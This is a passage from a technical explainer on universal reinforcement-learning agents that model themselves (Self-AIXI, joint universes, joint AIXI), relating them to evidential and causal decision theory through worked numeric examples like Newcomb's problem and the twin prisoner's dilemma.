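The theorem compares the two policies using the agent's own estimates. To show that Self-AIXI actually earns as much reward as AIXI in μ, Catt and colleagues also have to assume that ξ comes to predict accurately what would happen if the agent switched to AIXI's policy.

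Catt and colleagues gave no example of a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, but Wyeth and colleagues have since constructed one. The third assumption is more doubtful. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds except in some exotic classes of environments, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has proved it for any class. Wyeth complains that it "essentially assumes the conclusion", and the proof supports this criticism. By the end of step 2, any remaining loss must come from situations that the agent avoids because it expects to handle them badly, and the assumption limits how badly.

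### Adding exploration

Kim and Lee remove the assumption by making the agent explore. Their version of Self-AIXI picks a random action with probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. With two actions and τ = 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 0.05, and any given sequence of three actions has a probability of at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. An error in the forecast for one such sequence adds at least 1/8,000 of its size to the agent's average error. Since that average goes to 0, the error must too.

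Kim and Lee prove that if both mixtures still contain the truth, the agent's value eventually comes within ε of the best possible value in the true environment. From their inequalities, ε is about 2τ/(1 − γ), or 0.02 for τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may never explore enough to find the best policy.

Exploration can do permanent harm, however. With τ = 0.1, the agent in the first room enters the second after about 20 steps on average, and then presses the button with probability 0.95. If it doesn't press, it gets nothing from then on. The guarantee still holds in that case, because the best possible value is now 0 as well. Similarly, if the robot under the anvil explored at this rate and cutting the rope were one of its two actions, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of going 100 steps without cutting it. Catt and colleagues took AIXI's performance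 as their target partly because of a result that agents meeting the strongest standards of optimality are certain to die.

A guarantee of this kind does not require a separate self-model. Kim and Lee prove a similar one for their agent, AIQI, which models neither its policy nor its environment. Like Hibbard's agent, it predicts its future rewards directly from a record of how well earlier actions turned out. It differs in that it records each action's result, the discounted reward over H steps, only once all H rewards have arrived. But if AIQI learns from the record of another policy, it values each action by what that policy would do next, and may never become optimal.

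### Self-prediction in five small games

In an appendix, Catt and colleagues test self-prediction on a practical approximation of AIXI. They start from the program in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which replaces the universal mixture with one that can be computed efficiently. This mixture uses context tree weighting, which averages predictions based on longer and shorter stretches of recent history. To estimate an action's value, the program simulates possible futures with a tree search. It chooses simulated actions at random once a simulation goes beyond the part of the tree already built.

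The self-modelling version differs only in these simulated actions. It draws them from a second context tree, which has learned from the agent's own past actions. Both versions ran 500 simulations per step for 10,000 steps, once in each of five games. Both also took random actions at a rate that started at 0.2 and shrank by a factor of 0.999 per step, or about 200 random actions in all. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps:

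| Game | AIXI approximation | With self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-modelling agent did clearly better in the first three games. Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two, which are easier. The original program can also learn to play the first three optimally, but it needs more data and computation.

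With one run per game, the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Both agents searched many steps ahead, so the experiment doesn't test whether one-step choices can replace planning. It shows that a search works better when it simulates the agent's probable actions than when it simulates random ones. Searching this way is closer to how MuZero works than to Self-AIXI as defined.

### Independent beliefs about self and world

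Self-AIXI can learn some things about its own body that AIXI can't. Wyeth describes an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. The policies in ζ take the whole history as input, including Geiger counter readings, so Self-AIXI can learn that it acts erratically when the readings are high. If a job in such a room gives a reward of 1 when done properly and 0 otherwise, and the robot has done it properly half the time, it values the job at 0.5 and prefers safe work worth 0.6. The same calculation kept it out of the room with the button, but here the low forecast is correct. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off, since an agent built to trust its own plans can't account for interference with them.

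Meulemans and colleagues object that Self-AIXI still doesn't model itself as part of its environment. Its prior weight for any combination of a policy and an environment is the product of two separate weights, ω(π) · w(ν), so learning about its own policy doesn't change its beliefs about its environment. Suppose one of the identical warehouse robots doesn't know whether their shared program is careful or hasty, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If it believes that both robots run the same program, it can conclude from its own careful behavior that the other will be careful too. Self-AIXI can't represent this belief in its prior. It gives each of the four combinations of careful and hasty a weight of 0.25, so even when it is certain that it is careful, it still gives the other robot a 0.5 chance of being hasty.

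Wyeth and Hutter likewise call the independence assumption less general than a joint model of actions and percepts. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if a joint model's prior treats policy and environment as independent, the agent behaves exactly like one with two separate models. The objection therefore concerns the prior, and would not apply to every agent that calculates its self-model separately. Catt and colleagues say separate models have the advantage of letting people inspect the agent's beliefs about itself in isolation.

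The choice of prior may also matter less than it seems. Wyeth considers mixtures over programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. With these mixtures, the separate models and the joint model assign any history probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. If the factor is 1,000, using the worse of the two adds at most about 10 bits of prediction loss over the agent's lifetime. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is an embedded agent.

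Self-AIXI can learn from experience that another robot resembles it, because an environment in its mixture may depend on the agent's actions. One such environment contains a robot that always does what the agent does in the same situation. Suppose this environment starts with a weight of 0.01, and the alternative is that the other robot chooses between two actions at random. Each time the robots' actions match, the odds in favour of the first environment double, and after ten matches its probability is about 0.91. But when the two robots first meet, Self-AIXI has to act before it has seen any matches.

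## One model for the agent's actions and its observations

Self-AIXI has no basis for predicting the other robot at that first meeting because its prior treats the two robots' programs as unrelated. Suppose a robot instead assigns a probability of 0.5 to both running the same program, and otherwise treats the programs as independent, with careful and hasty ones equally likely. "Both careful" and "both hasty" then start with 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 each, and the two mixed cases with 0.125 each. If the robot learns from its own behaviour that its program is careful, the probability that the other robot is careful too becomes 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. To hold such a prior, the robot needs hypotheses that cover its own behaviour and the rest of the world together.

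### Universes

The universes of Meulemans and colleagues are hypotheses of this kind. A universe λ gives a probability to every history, including histories that break off just after an action. Two ratios then describe the agent and its surroundings:

λ(a | h) = λ(ha) / λ(h) and λ(e | h, a) = λ(hae) / λ(ha).

The agent part of a universe gives the probabilities of the agent's actions, and the environment part gives the probabilities of its observations. The environment part may contain other agents that learn and form beliefs about this one. As long as no history has zero probability, a universe contains the same information as a policy paired with an environment. The difference from Self-AIXI is that the weight of a pair doesn't have to be the product of one weight for the policy and another for the environment.

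Meulemans and colleagues measure this difference with the logarithm of w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)), where w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy or that environment. For the robots, "both careful" scores log₂(0.375 / 0.25) = 0.58 bits, and each mixed case scores −1. The score is the amount by which the joint prior lowers the upper limit on the agent's total prediction loss, so a negative score means the limit rises. The limit is 2 bits in every case with separate models, but with the joint prior it is about 1.4 bits if the robots are alike and 3 bits if they differ. An agent with a joint prior therefore does better in worlds that contain agents like itself, and may do worse in others.

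A simplicity prior favours the first kind of world without help from a designer. If each robot runs a 10,000-bit program, a universe with two different programs takes about 20,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two copies takes only slightly more than 10,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that policy and environment are never independent under Solomonoff's prior over universes, whatever programming language defines the prior, and that the score has no upper limit.

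### Two updates at every step

The agent averages its universes into a mixture ρ. It updates the weights twice per step, first on its own action and then on the percept:

ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)

w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | ha) · λ(e | h, a)

w(λ | hae) = w(λ | ha) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

The first line is the self-model and the third is the environment model. Both use the same set of weights.

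Suppose an agent has a button and can see a lamp, and considers two universes equally likely. In the "bright" universe, it presses the button with probability 0.9 and the lamp lights with probability 0.8. In the "dim" universe, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The button does not affect the lamp in either universe.

1. The self-model predicts a press with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.
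2. The agent presses, which raises the weight of the bright universe to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75.
3. The environment model now predicts light with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Before the press, the figure was 0.5.
4. If the lamp lights, the weight of the bright universe rises again, to 0.75 × 0.8 / 0.65 ≈ 0.92. If the lamp stays dark, the weight falls to about 0.43.

If the agent had not pressed the button, the weight of the bright universe would have dropped to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125, and the predicted chance of light to 0.275.

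A dualistic agent has no step 2. If a designer split each universe into an agent part and an environment part and gave AIXI only the environment parts, with the same weights, AIXI would predict light with probability 0.5 whether or not it pressed. Meulemans and colleagues use a similar example to show that this conversion changes the agent's predictions. They take two equally likely universes that mirror each other. In each, the agent takes its usual action with probability 0.9, and the usual percept follows with probability 0.9. After seeing itself take the first universe's usual action, the joint agent expects that universe's usual percept with probability 0.82, while the converted agent still assigns it 0.5.

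The designer could instead give AIXI a single environment that copies ρ(e | h, a) exactly. AIXI would then make the same plans as the joint agent, but it would be certain which environment it was in, while the joint agent still wouldn't know whether its universe is bright or dim. This difference matters for exploration methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Such methods can't make an agent explore if it has only one hypothesis.

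### The embedded best response

To choose an action, Meulemans and colleagues' agent looks for the policy that does best according to the environment model. They call this policy the embedded best response. It uses AIXI's formula for Q*, with ρ in place of ξ. The self-model does not appear in the formula, but the agent parts of the universes still affect the result because they determine how an action changes the weights.

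If the reward is 1 for light and 0 for darkness, the lamp agent presses at every step, since pressing always raises the predicted chance of light. It still presses if light is worth 0.8 and leaving the button alone is worth 0.2, because the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 for pressing and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.42 for resting. The converted agent rests, because it expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from pressing and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 from resting. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in the way the lamp agent does. Meulemans and colleagues let it do so, partly because this allows new forms of cooperation, and partly because current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent an intervention from outside.

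They describe the result as an agent that acts as if its actions decide which universe it lives in. Suppose each universe is a fixed script, and there are four equally likely scripts. The agent presses in two of them, one with a total value of 0.9 and the other 0.3, and rests in the other two, which each have a total value of 0.5. Pressing rules out the scripts in which it rests and leaves an average of 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so the agent presses. The next percept may then show that it is in the script worth 0.3. The agent can choose among scripts only through its actions, and its percepts correct its beliefs about which script it is in.

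### Actions that the model rules out

The environment model is the ratio ρ(hae) / ρ(ha), which is undefined when ρ(ha) is zero. If the agent pressed with certainty in both the bright and the dim universe, the predicted effect of resting would be 0 divided by 0, and the agent could not compare the two actions. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require ρ to give every history a positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty.

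The condition is easy to meet by including one universe that produces all actions and percepts at random. Suppose this universe has a weight of 0.001 and the agent always presses in the other two universes. If the agent considers resting, only the random universe allows that action, so the agent predicts a 0.5 chance of light. It would predict the same chance if the weight were a millionth. If the designer instead chose a universe in which the lamp goes out for good as soon as the agent rests, the predicted chance would be 0. An agent with that belief never rests, so it never discovers its mistake.

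Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, some set of such "dogmatic beliefs" makes that policy an embedded best response. Nothing the agent observes while following the policy contradicts those beliefs, so an embedded best response can be a very bad policy even when the agent's predictions are perfectly accurate.

Better self-knowledge doesn't solve this problem. As the self-model learns a deterministic policy, the probability of every other action shrinks towards 0. To define predictions for those actions in the limit, Meulemans and colleagues use a sequence of models that each give the actions some probability. For example, the models might give resting a probability of 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, and predict light after resting with probability 0.3 each time, so the limit is 0.3. Another sequence could approach the same self-model and have a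 limit of 0.9, and the agent's actual behaviour doesn't determine which limit is right.

### A truth that depends on the planner

The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies to universes as well as environments. If the true universe has positive weight, ρ comes to predict both the agent's actions and its percepts correctly. But the true universe consists of the real environment together with the agent's real policy, and the agent computes that policy from ρ.

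The lamp agent does not meet this condition. When light gives a reward of 1 and pressing has no penalty, the agent always presses, but neither universe in its model contains an agent that always presses. Suppose the lamp really lights with probability 0.2. After ten presses, two of which light the lamp, the presses favour the bright universe by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, while the lamp's behaviour favours the dim one by a factor of 4⁶ = 4,096. The agent therefore gives the bright universe a weight of about 0.94 and predicts that the lamp will light after the next press with probability 0.79.

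Adding the true universe to the agent's model may not repair it, because the addition can change what the agent does and make that universe false. Suppose the added universe is one in which the agent always presses and the lamp lights with probability 0.2, as has been the case so far. It starts with a weight of 0.01, the other two have 0.495 each, and the agent cares only about its next reward. After five presses with no light, the new universe has a weight of 0.87. If the agent presses again, the predicted chance of light is 0.215. If it rests, it rules out the new universe, in which it never rests, and the other two give light a probability of 0.220. The agent therefore rests, which makes the new universe false.

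Meulemans and colleagues point out that any change to the prior or the planning method can change the agent's policy and therefore the true universe. In the usual dualistic setting, the true environment stays the same however the agent plans. The designer of a joint agent therefore needs a set of universes that contains the agent produced by using that set. Meulemans and colleagues construct two such sets, one using a new device called the reflective universal inductor.

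### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, an agent without any such construction. It applies Solomonoff's original mixture, which predicts sequences of symbols, to a sequence of alternating actions and percepts. It then plans with the resulting environment model, so it is an embedded best response with a universal prior. This is the most direct way to put AIXI's own actions inside its model. Researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, but no one had proved it.

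The mixture contains every universe whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Joint AIXI's planning is too hard to compute for any program to do this for the true universe, so that universe is outside the mixture and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Because it is hard to prove anything useful about the agent's actions, Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and asked whether the mixture would still learn how the environment responds.

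In their test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives a reward equal to its choice. They prove that for some incomputable sequence of actions, the joint mixture never settles on the rule that the reward equals the action. The proof adapts a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before.

AIXI's mixture has no such difficulty. If the echo environment has a weight of 0.01, AIXI's mixture always gives the whole series of rewards a probability of at least 0.01, whatever the actions and however long the series. The corresponding probability in the joint mixture falls to 0. Even a small error can cause this if it keeps recurring. For example, if a mixture gave the correct reward a probability of 0.9 once every hundred steps and a probability of 1 at all other steps, the probability of the whole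 series would be about 0.00003 after 10,000 steps. The two mixtures differ because an environment in AIXI's mixture only has to predict percepts, while a universe in the joint mixture also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the actions, and no program can keep predicting an incomputable sequence.

The positive result depends on a small change, normalising Solomonoff's mixture. The mixture is a semimeasure, like AIXI's environments, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each of them by their sum so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised joint mixture learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. The probability of the correct next percept goes to 1 for any sequence of actions, even if an adversary chooses them.

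Because the echo environment is deterministic, the two theorems together show what goes wrong in it. The mixture learns that the wrong reward won't come, but it still leaves some probability for no percept coming at all. At some step it might assign 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.399 for no percept. Normalisation turns the 0.6 into 0.6 / 0.601 ≈ 0.998. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret a shortfall like the 0.399 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, so on their reading joint AIXI would understand the echo and still expect that it might die.

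The positive result does not cover environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to them, but the question is open. The result also doesn't establish how quickly the agent's predictions become accurate, whereas AIXI's total prediction loss has a known upper bound.

A more important limit of the negative result is that joint AIXI chooses its own actions. In the echo environment, action 1 earns a reward and action 0 does not. If the agent ever settles on 1, the rest of its history is all ones, which the mixture easily learns to predict. To reproduce the failure, the agent would have to keep switching between the two actions forever, in a pattern that no program could generate. The theorem does not show that it would. It rules out a guarantee like AIXI's, which holds for every sequence of actions, but Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns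 to behave well in reasonable environments.

They also mention another mixture that avoids the problem. It keeps only the environment part of each universe and updates the weights using only percepts. With the two lamp universes, it would predict light with probability 0.5 after a press. Up to a constant factor, it gives every series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture and the joint mixture do, so it learns the echo. Actions still provide some evidence in this mixture, because a single hypothesis may itself be an average of several universes. For example, one hypothesis could be the even mixture of the bright and dim universes, which would predict light with probability 0.65 after a press.

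### Planning with a model that predicts the planner

An agent that uses one model both to choose and to predict its actions can end up with several answers to the same question. Before its first step, the lamp agent's self-model gives pressing a probability of 0.6, yet the agent plans to press every time. Suppose it plans two presses. It predicts that the lamp will light after the first press with probability 0.65. It counts the planned second press as further evidence for the bright universe, so it predicts light after that press with probability of about 0.72. The predicted chance rises even though, within each universe, the chance of light is the same for every press.

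If the agent treated its whole plan as evidence from the start, planning two presses would raise the probability of the bright universe to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9, and the predicted chance of light would be 0.74 at both steps. The embedded best response doesn't do this. Wyeth and Hutter remark that joint AIXI is arguably short-sighted for the same reason, since it plans ahead but ignores its intended future actions when it predicts the next percept.

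The self-model can instead predict the later actions. Meulemans and colleagues define a one-step planner that works like Self-AIXI, except that a single set of weights covers both the agent and its environment. With this planner, the lamp agent's forecast after a first press is 0.65 at every later step, because the agent no longer plans to produce more evidence. A k-step planner searches k actions ahead and uses the self-model after that.

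These planners can get stuck because of low expectations of themselves, as Self-AIXI did outside the locked room. Meulemans and colleagues use Solomonoff's prior itself to disprove Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the "sensible off-policy" condition fails only in exotic cases. They choose a programming language that makes the agent almost certain from the start that it will always take one particular action. The agent also expects to return to that action after any k steps of doing otherwise. They describe a computable environment in which a planner with a fixed horizon of k steps, such as Self-AIXI, never converges to the best response, even if the true universe has positive weight.

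For example, suppose a better room is three doors away. An agent that plans two steps ahead will never set out if it expects to turn back after the second door. The proof shows that a simplicity prior is not enough to prevent such failures, but it relies on a specially chosen language, so it does not show that they are common.

The "sensible off-policy" condition is unnecessary if the agent plans further ahead as time goes on. With rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after k steps can account for at most γᵏ of the value. For γ = 0.9, that is 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if k grows without limit, the agent's policy gets arbitrarily close to the best response. But as k grows, the self-model contributes less and less to the agent's choices, and the agent must do almost all of the search that self-prediction was supposed to spare it.

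## Whether an agent's own action is evidence about the world

The agent with the lamp pressed its button because pressing it was evidence that the agent lived in a bright universe, even though the button had no effect on the lamp. Philosophers have argued about such choices since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Evidential decision theorists think the agent should treat the action it is considering as evidence about the world, while causal decision theorists think it should consider only the action's effects.

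### Two rules for sequences of choices

Most of that debate concerns single choices. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both theories to an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent has a model μ in which a hidden state s influences both its actions and its percepts. It knows neither s nor its own future actions. After history h, it can predict the result of action a in two ways:

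evidential: μ(e | h, a) = Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)

causal: μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

Both rules give the same prediction for any given hidden state and differ only in how they weight the states. Evidential conditioning first updates the agent's belief about s on the action it is considering, while causal conditioning leaves that belief unchanged. The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, stands for an action imposed from outside, which cuts the link from s to a. For the lamp agent, the probability of light after a press is 0.65 under evidential conditioning and 0.5 under causal conditioning.

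In one of the paper's examples, half of all agents carry a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. A carrier pets a kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy agent with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1, and having the parasite is worth −10. An evidential agent values petting at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting at 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so it doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent keeps its probability of having the parasite at 0.5 whichever action it considers. It values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it pets the kitten.

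Under this causal rule, only present and future actions don't count as evidence. Once the agent has petted the kitten, the action is part of h, and the causal agent also gives itself a 0.8 chance of having the parasite. Meulemans and colleagues describe a stricter causal rule, under which only percepts change the weights.

Evidential conditioning also has two versions, because an agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose the agent can first pay 4 for a doctor who removes the parasite. If it skips the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, but a carrier meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. An agent that counts only its next action as evidence values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. An agent that counts its whole policy treats its intention not to pet kittens as a sign of health, so it values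 skipping at about −3.5 and skips. This difference depends on a detail of the model, in which agents that have fallen ill still take a second, meaningless action that fits the policy only half the time. Without that action, the second agent would value skipping at about −5.1, and both agents would see the doctor. Causal conditioning has only one version, because an imposed action carries no evidence no matter when it occurs.

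### What each rule costs

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If he is wrong one time in a hundred, an evidential agent values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so it takes one. A causal agent that thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. It takes both, which leaves it $1,000 better off whatever the closed box contains. With these sums, the two agents choose differently whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

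Everitt and colleagues add an earlier choice to the problem. In one variant, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs, because the contract raises its expected total from $501,000 to $700,000. The evidential agent declines, because it expects $990,000 without the contract. In another variant, the agent can look into the closed box for free before choosing. After looking, either agent would take both boxes. The evidential agent therefore expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it chooses not to look.

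The authors judge a decision rule by how much the agent ends up with. Causal conditioning leaves the agent with less in Newcomb's problem, and evidential conditioning leaves it with less in the kitten example, so the authors accept neither as the final answer.

An agent's own reasoning breaks the correlation between its action and the world in the kitten problem but not in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten whether or not it has the parasite, so its refusal is no evidence about its health. Half of these agents still carry the parasite, so as a group they average −5, while causal agents average −4. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 apply to creatures whose petting depends on the parasite, not to an agent that follows a fixed rule. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent's rule will lead it to do, so agents that take one box find the million 99 times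 in 100.

Another difficulty with causal conditioning is that it needs information that no history can supply. A designer can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the differences between them as chance, without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and percepts. This doesn't change how an evidential agent behaves, but it makes a causal agent behave like an evidential one. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

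### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The case for learning from one's own action is clearest when another agent runs the same program. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the twin acts alike. An evidential agent then expects

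cooperating: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

defecting: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperation is better when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, or when p exceeds 5/7 (about 0.71). Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of 3/4.

A causal agent assigns a probability q to its twin cooperating, and q is the same whatever the agent itself does. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is always higher. Two causal agents therefore defect and get 1 each, while two evidential agents that are confident they are alike cooperate and get 3 each.

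The two warehouse robots can play this game at their first meeting, each running either a careful program that cooperates or a hasty one that defects. A robot whose prior links the robots' programs, as before, has p = 0.75. It expects 2.25 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it cooperates. Self-AIXI treats the robots' programs as unrelated, so it has p = 0.5. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

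### How alike other agents are likely to be

At a first meeting, p depends entirely on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues use the term "functional similarity" for the information an agent's policy provides about its environment, and they measure it by the logarithmic score that compares a joint prior with separate ones. Agents may be similar because the same process produced them, as when several AI systems share a base model or several animals share genes. They may also have independently reached the same solution to a common problem. An agent that is unsure how this common cause shaped it can learn something about the cause, and therefore about the other agents, from its own behaviour.

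Similar agents don't have to be complete copies. Under a simplicity prior, the degree of similarity is roughly

K(policy) + K(environment) − K(universe),

plus a constant. Suppose the environment is mainly another agent, each agent's program takes 10,000 bits, and 6,000 of those bits are a planning routine that both share. A description of the universe needs to include the routine only once, so it takes about 14,000 bits, and the degree of similarity is about 6,000 bits. A universe in which the two agents had unrelated planning routines of the same length would start with 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ times the weight.

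Meulemans and colleagues prove that similarity has no upper limit for many kinds of shared routine. The main condition is that someone could reconstruct the routine by observing the behaviour of the program that contains it. They also prove that if universes occur with the probabilities the joint prior assigns them, the joint prior predicts at least as well on average as separate priors for policy and environment.

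These results support a joint prior in general, but they don't give a value of p for any particular opponent. The universes in the main proof are contrived, as the authors acknowledge. Two robots might share thousands of bits of code for reading a camera but nothing that affects whether they cooperate. Their similarity would then be high, but p would still be 0.5.

### Equilibria between embedded agents

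In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' actual policies. A player considering a different move assumes that the others' policies would stay the same, so mutual cooperation between twins is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives for players whose policies may be related.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens in the game contradicts those beliefs. Agents may still disagree about what would have happened after moves that nobody makes. In an embedded equilibrium, all agents know one another's policies and evaluate such moves using the same probability distribution over the universes that the game allows. For instance, if the game requires its two players to be copies, they have the same policy in every allowed universe.

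Mutual cooperation between twins can satisfy both definitions. Suppose an agent gives "both cooperate" a probability of 0.999 and "both defect" a probability of 0.001. If it considers defecting, it predicts that its twin will defect too, so it compares a payoff of 1 for defecting with 3 for cooperating, and cooperates. The comparison stays the same however close the probability of "both cooperate" gets to 1.

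But suppose the agent expects each player to defect by accident with probability 0.001, independently of the other. As that probability approaches zero, the agent again becomes certain that both will cooperate. But when it considers defecting, it predicts that its twin will almost certainly cooperate. It therefore expects a payoff of about 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so it defects. Even when both twins are certain of mutual cooperation, whether it lasts depends on what each predicts about the other when considering defection.

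The main convergence result concerns repeated games in which the agents see one another's moves and know their own payoffs. Each agent's mixture must have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. Then for any ε above 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, apart from errors of up to ε in their beliefs. If they all use the same mixture, their play also comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium. When agents have private observations and must learn their rewards, only a weaker version of the first result holds.

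Meulemans and colleagues work through a case in which two identical agents with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is its exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Because they run the same program, their moves always match, and every match is evidence that they are copies. An agent cooperates once it gives that hypothesis a probability above one half. If m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far, the condition is

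α > m / (1 + m).

Suppose α is 0.1 and m halves with each round. After three rounds of defection the right-hand side is 0.11, and after four it is 0.06, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. But if a fifth of the prior is on policies that keep defecting for as long as the other player does, m never falls below 0.2. The agents then cooperate only if α is above 1/6, so with an α of 0.1 they defect forever.

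A dualistic agent also starts to cooperate under the same condition if it gives weight α to an environment that copies its every move. It does so in the false belief that its choice causes the other agent's. The joint model has the advantage of justifying a large α, because a universe with two copies of one program is simple to describe. Meulemans and colleagues consider a large weight on the copying environment much harder to justify.

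### The imitator and the two boxes

The opposing view comes from work on imitation. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026), an agent also uses a mixture of hypotheses that each generate both actions and observations. It needs such hypotheses because it learns how to behave from patterns in what others do. However, its own actions never change their weights. After t steps, the weight of hypothesis ν is proportional to

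w(ν) · ν(o₁ | a₁) · ν(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · … · ν(oₜ | a₁o₁ … aₜ),

where w(ν) is the prior weight and o stands for an observation. The probabilities that ν gave to the actions do not appear. To act, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to these weights and does what that hypothesis would generate next.

This rule prevents a mistake that Ortega calls "learning from one's own actions". For example, suppose an imitator has watched experts who know which of two boxes holds a prize and always point to it. It then faces two new boxes with no clue to their contents. It gives a weight of 0.5 to the hypothesis that the prize is on the left and the agent points left, and 0.5 to the hypothesis that the prize is on the right and the agent points right. It samples the first hypothesis and points left. If it treats its gesture as evidence, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 1 / 0.5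 = 1, and the imitator becomes certain that the prize is on the left, although it picked the box at random.

This mistake can lead the imitator to choose the worse option. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and the imitator can either open its chosen box at once or first pay 0.2 to have both boxes weighed and find out where the prize is. It values opening the box at 1 and weighing at 0.8, so it opens the box. Opening the box is actually worth 0.5, so an imitator that had left its weights at 0.5 would have paid for the weighing.

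The causal rule of Everitt and colleagues would not prevent this mistake. The imitator would give each box an even chance while deciding where to point, but once it pointed, that action would enter its history and count as evidence at the next step. Only the stricter rule, under which an agent's own actions never count as evidence, keeps the weights at 0.5.

Under Ortega's rule, the same gesture is evidence when an expert makes it, because the learner observes the gesture and the expert knew where the prize was. Ortega also proves a guarantee for settings in which the agent sometimes sees a demonstration of what to do in its place and sometimes has to act itself. If the demonstrated behaviour is computable, the total divergence between the agent's choices and that behaviour is finite, so the agent makes only finitely many large errors.

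Wyeth and Hutter consider the mixture that weights its hypotheses in the same way and learns the echo environment whatever the agent does. They remark that it seems to give some weight to both decision theories but updates those weights by causal standards.

### Whose behaviour the hypotheses describe

The twin and the imitator apply the same formula, but only the twin's hypotheses describe the process that produced its action. The same program determines both twins' moves, so one move is good evidence of the other. The imitator's hypotheses only cover pointing by an expert who has seen the prize, but its own gesture came from a random draw that had no connection with the boxes.

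To learn from its own action, an agent must also be uncertain about something that influences that action. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, evidential and causal conditioning give the same predictions when there is only one possible hidden state. They note that a logical connection can still remain. For example, when an agent plays against its own source code, the opponent defects if and only if the agent does. Neither rule can represent this connection, because no cause produces it.

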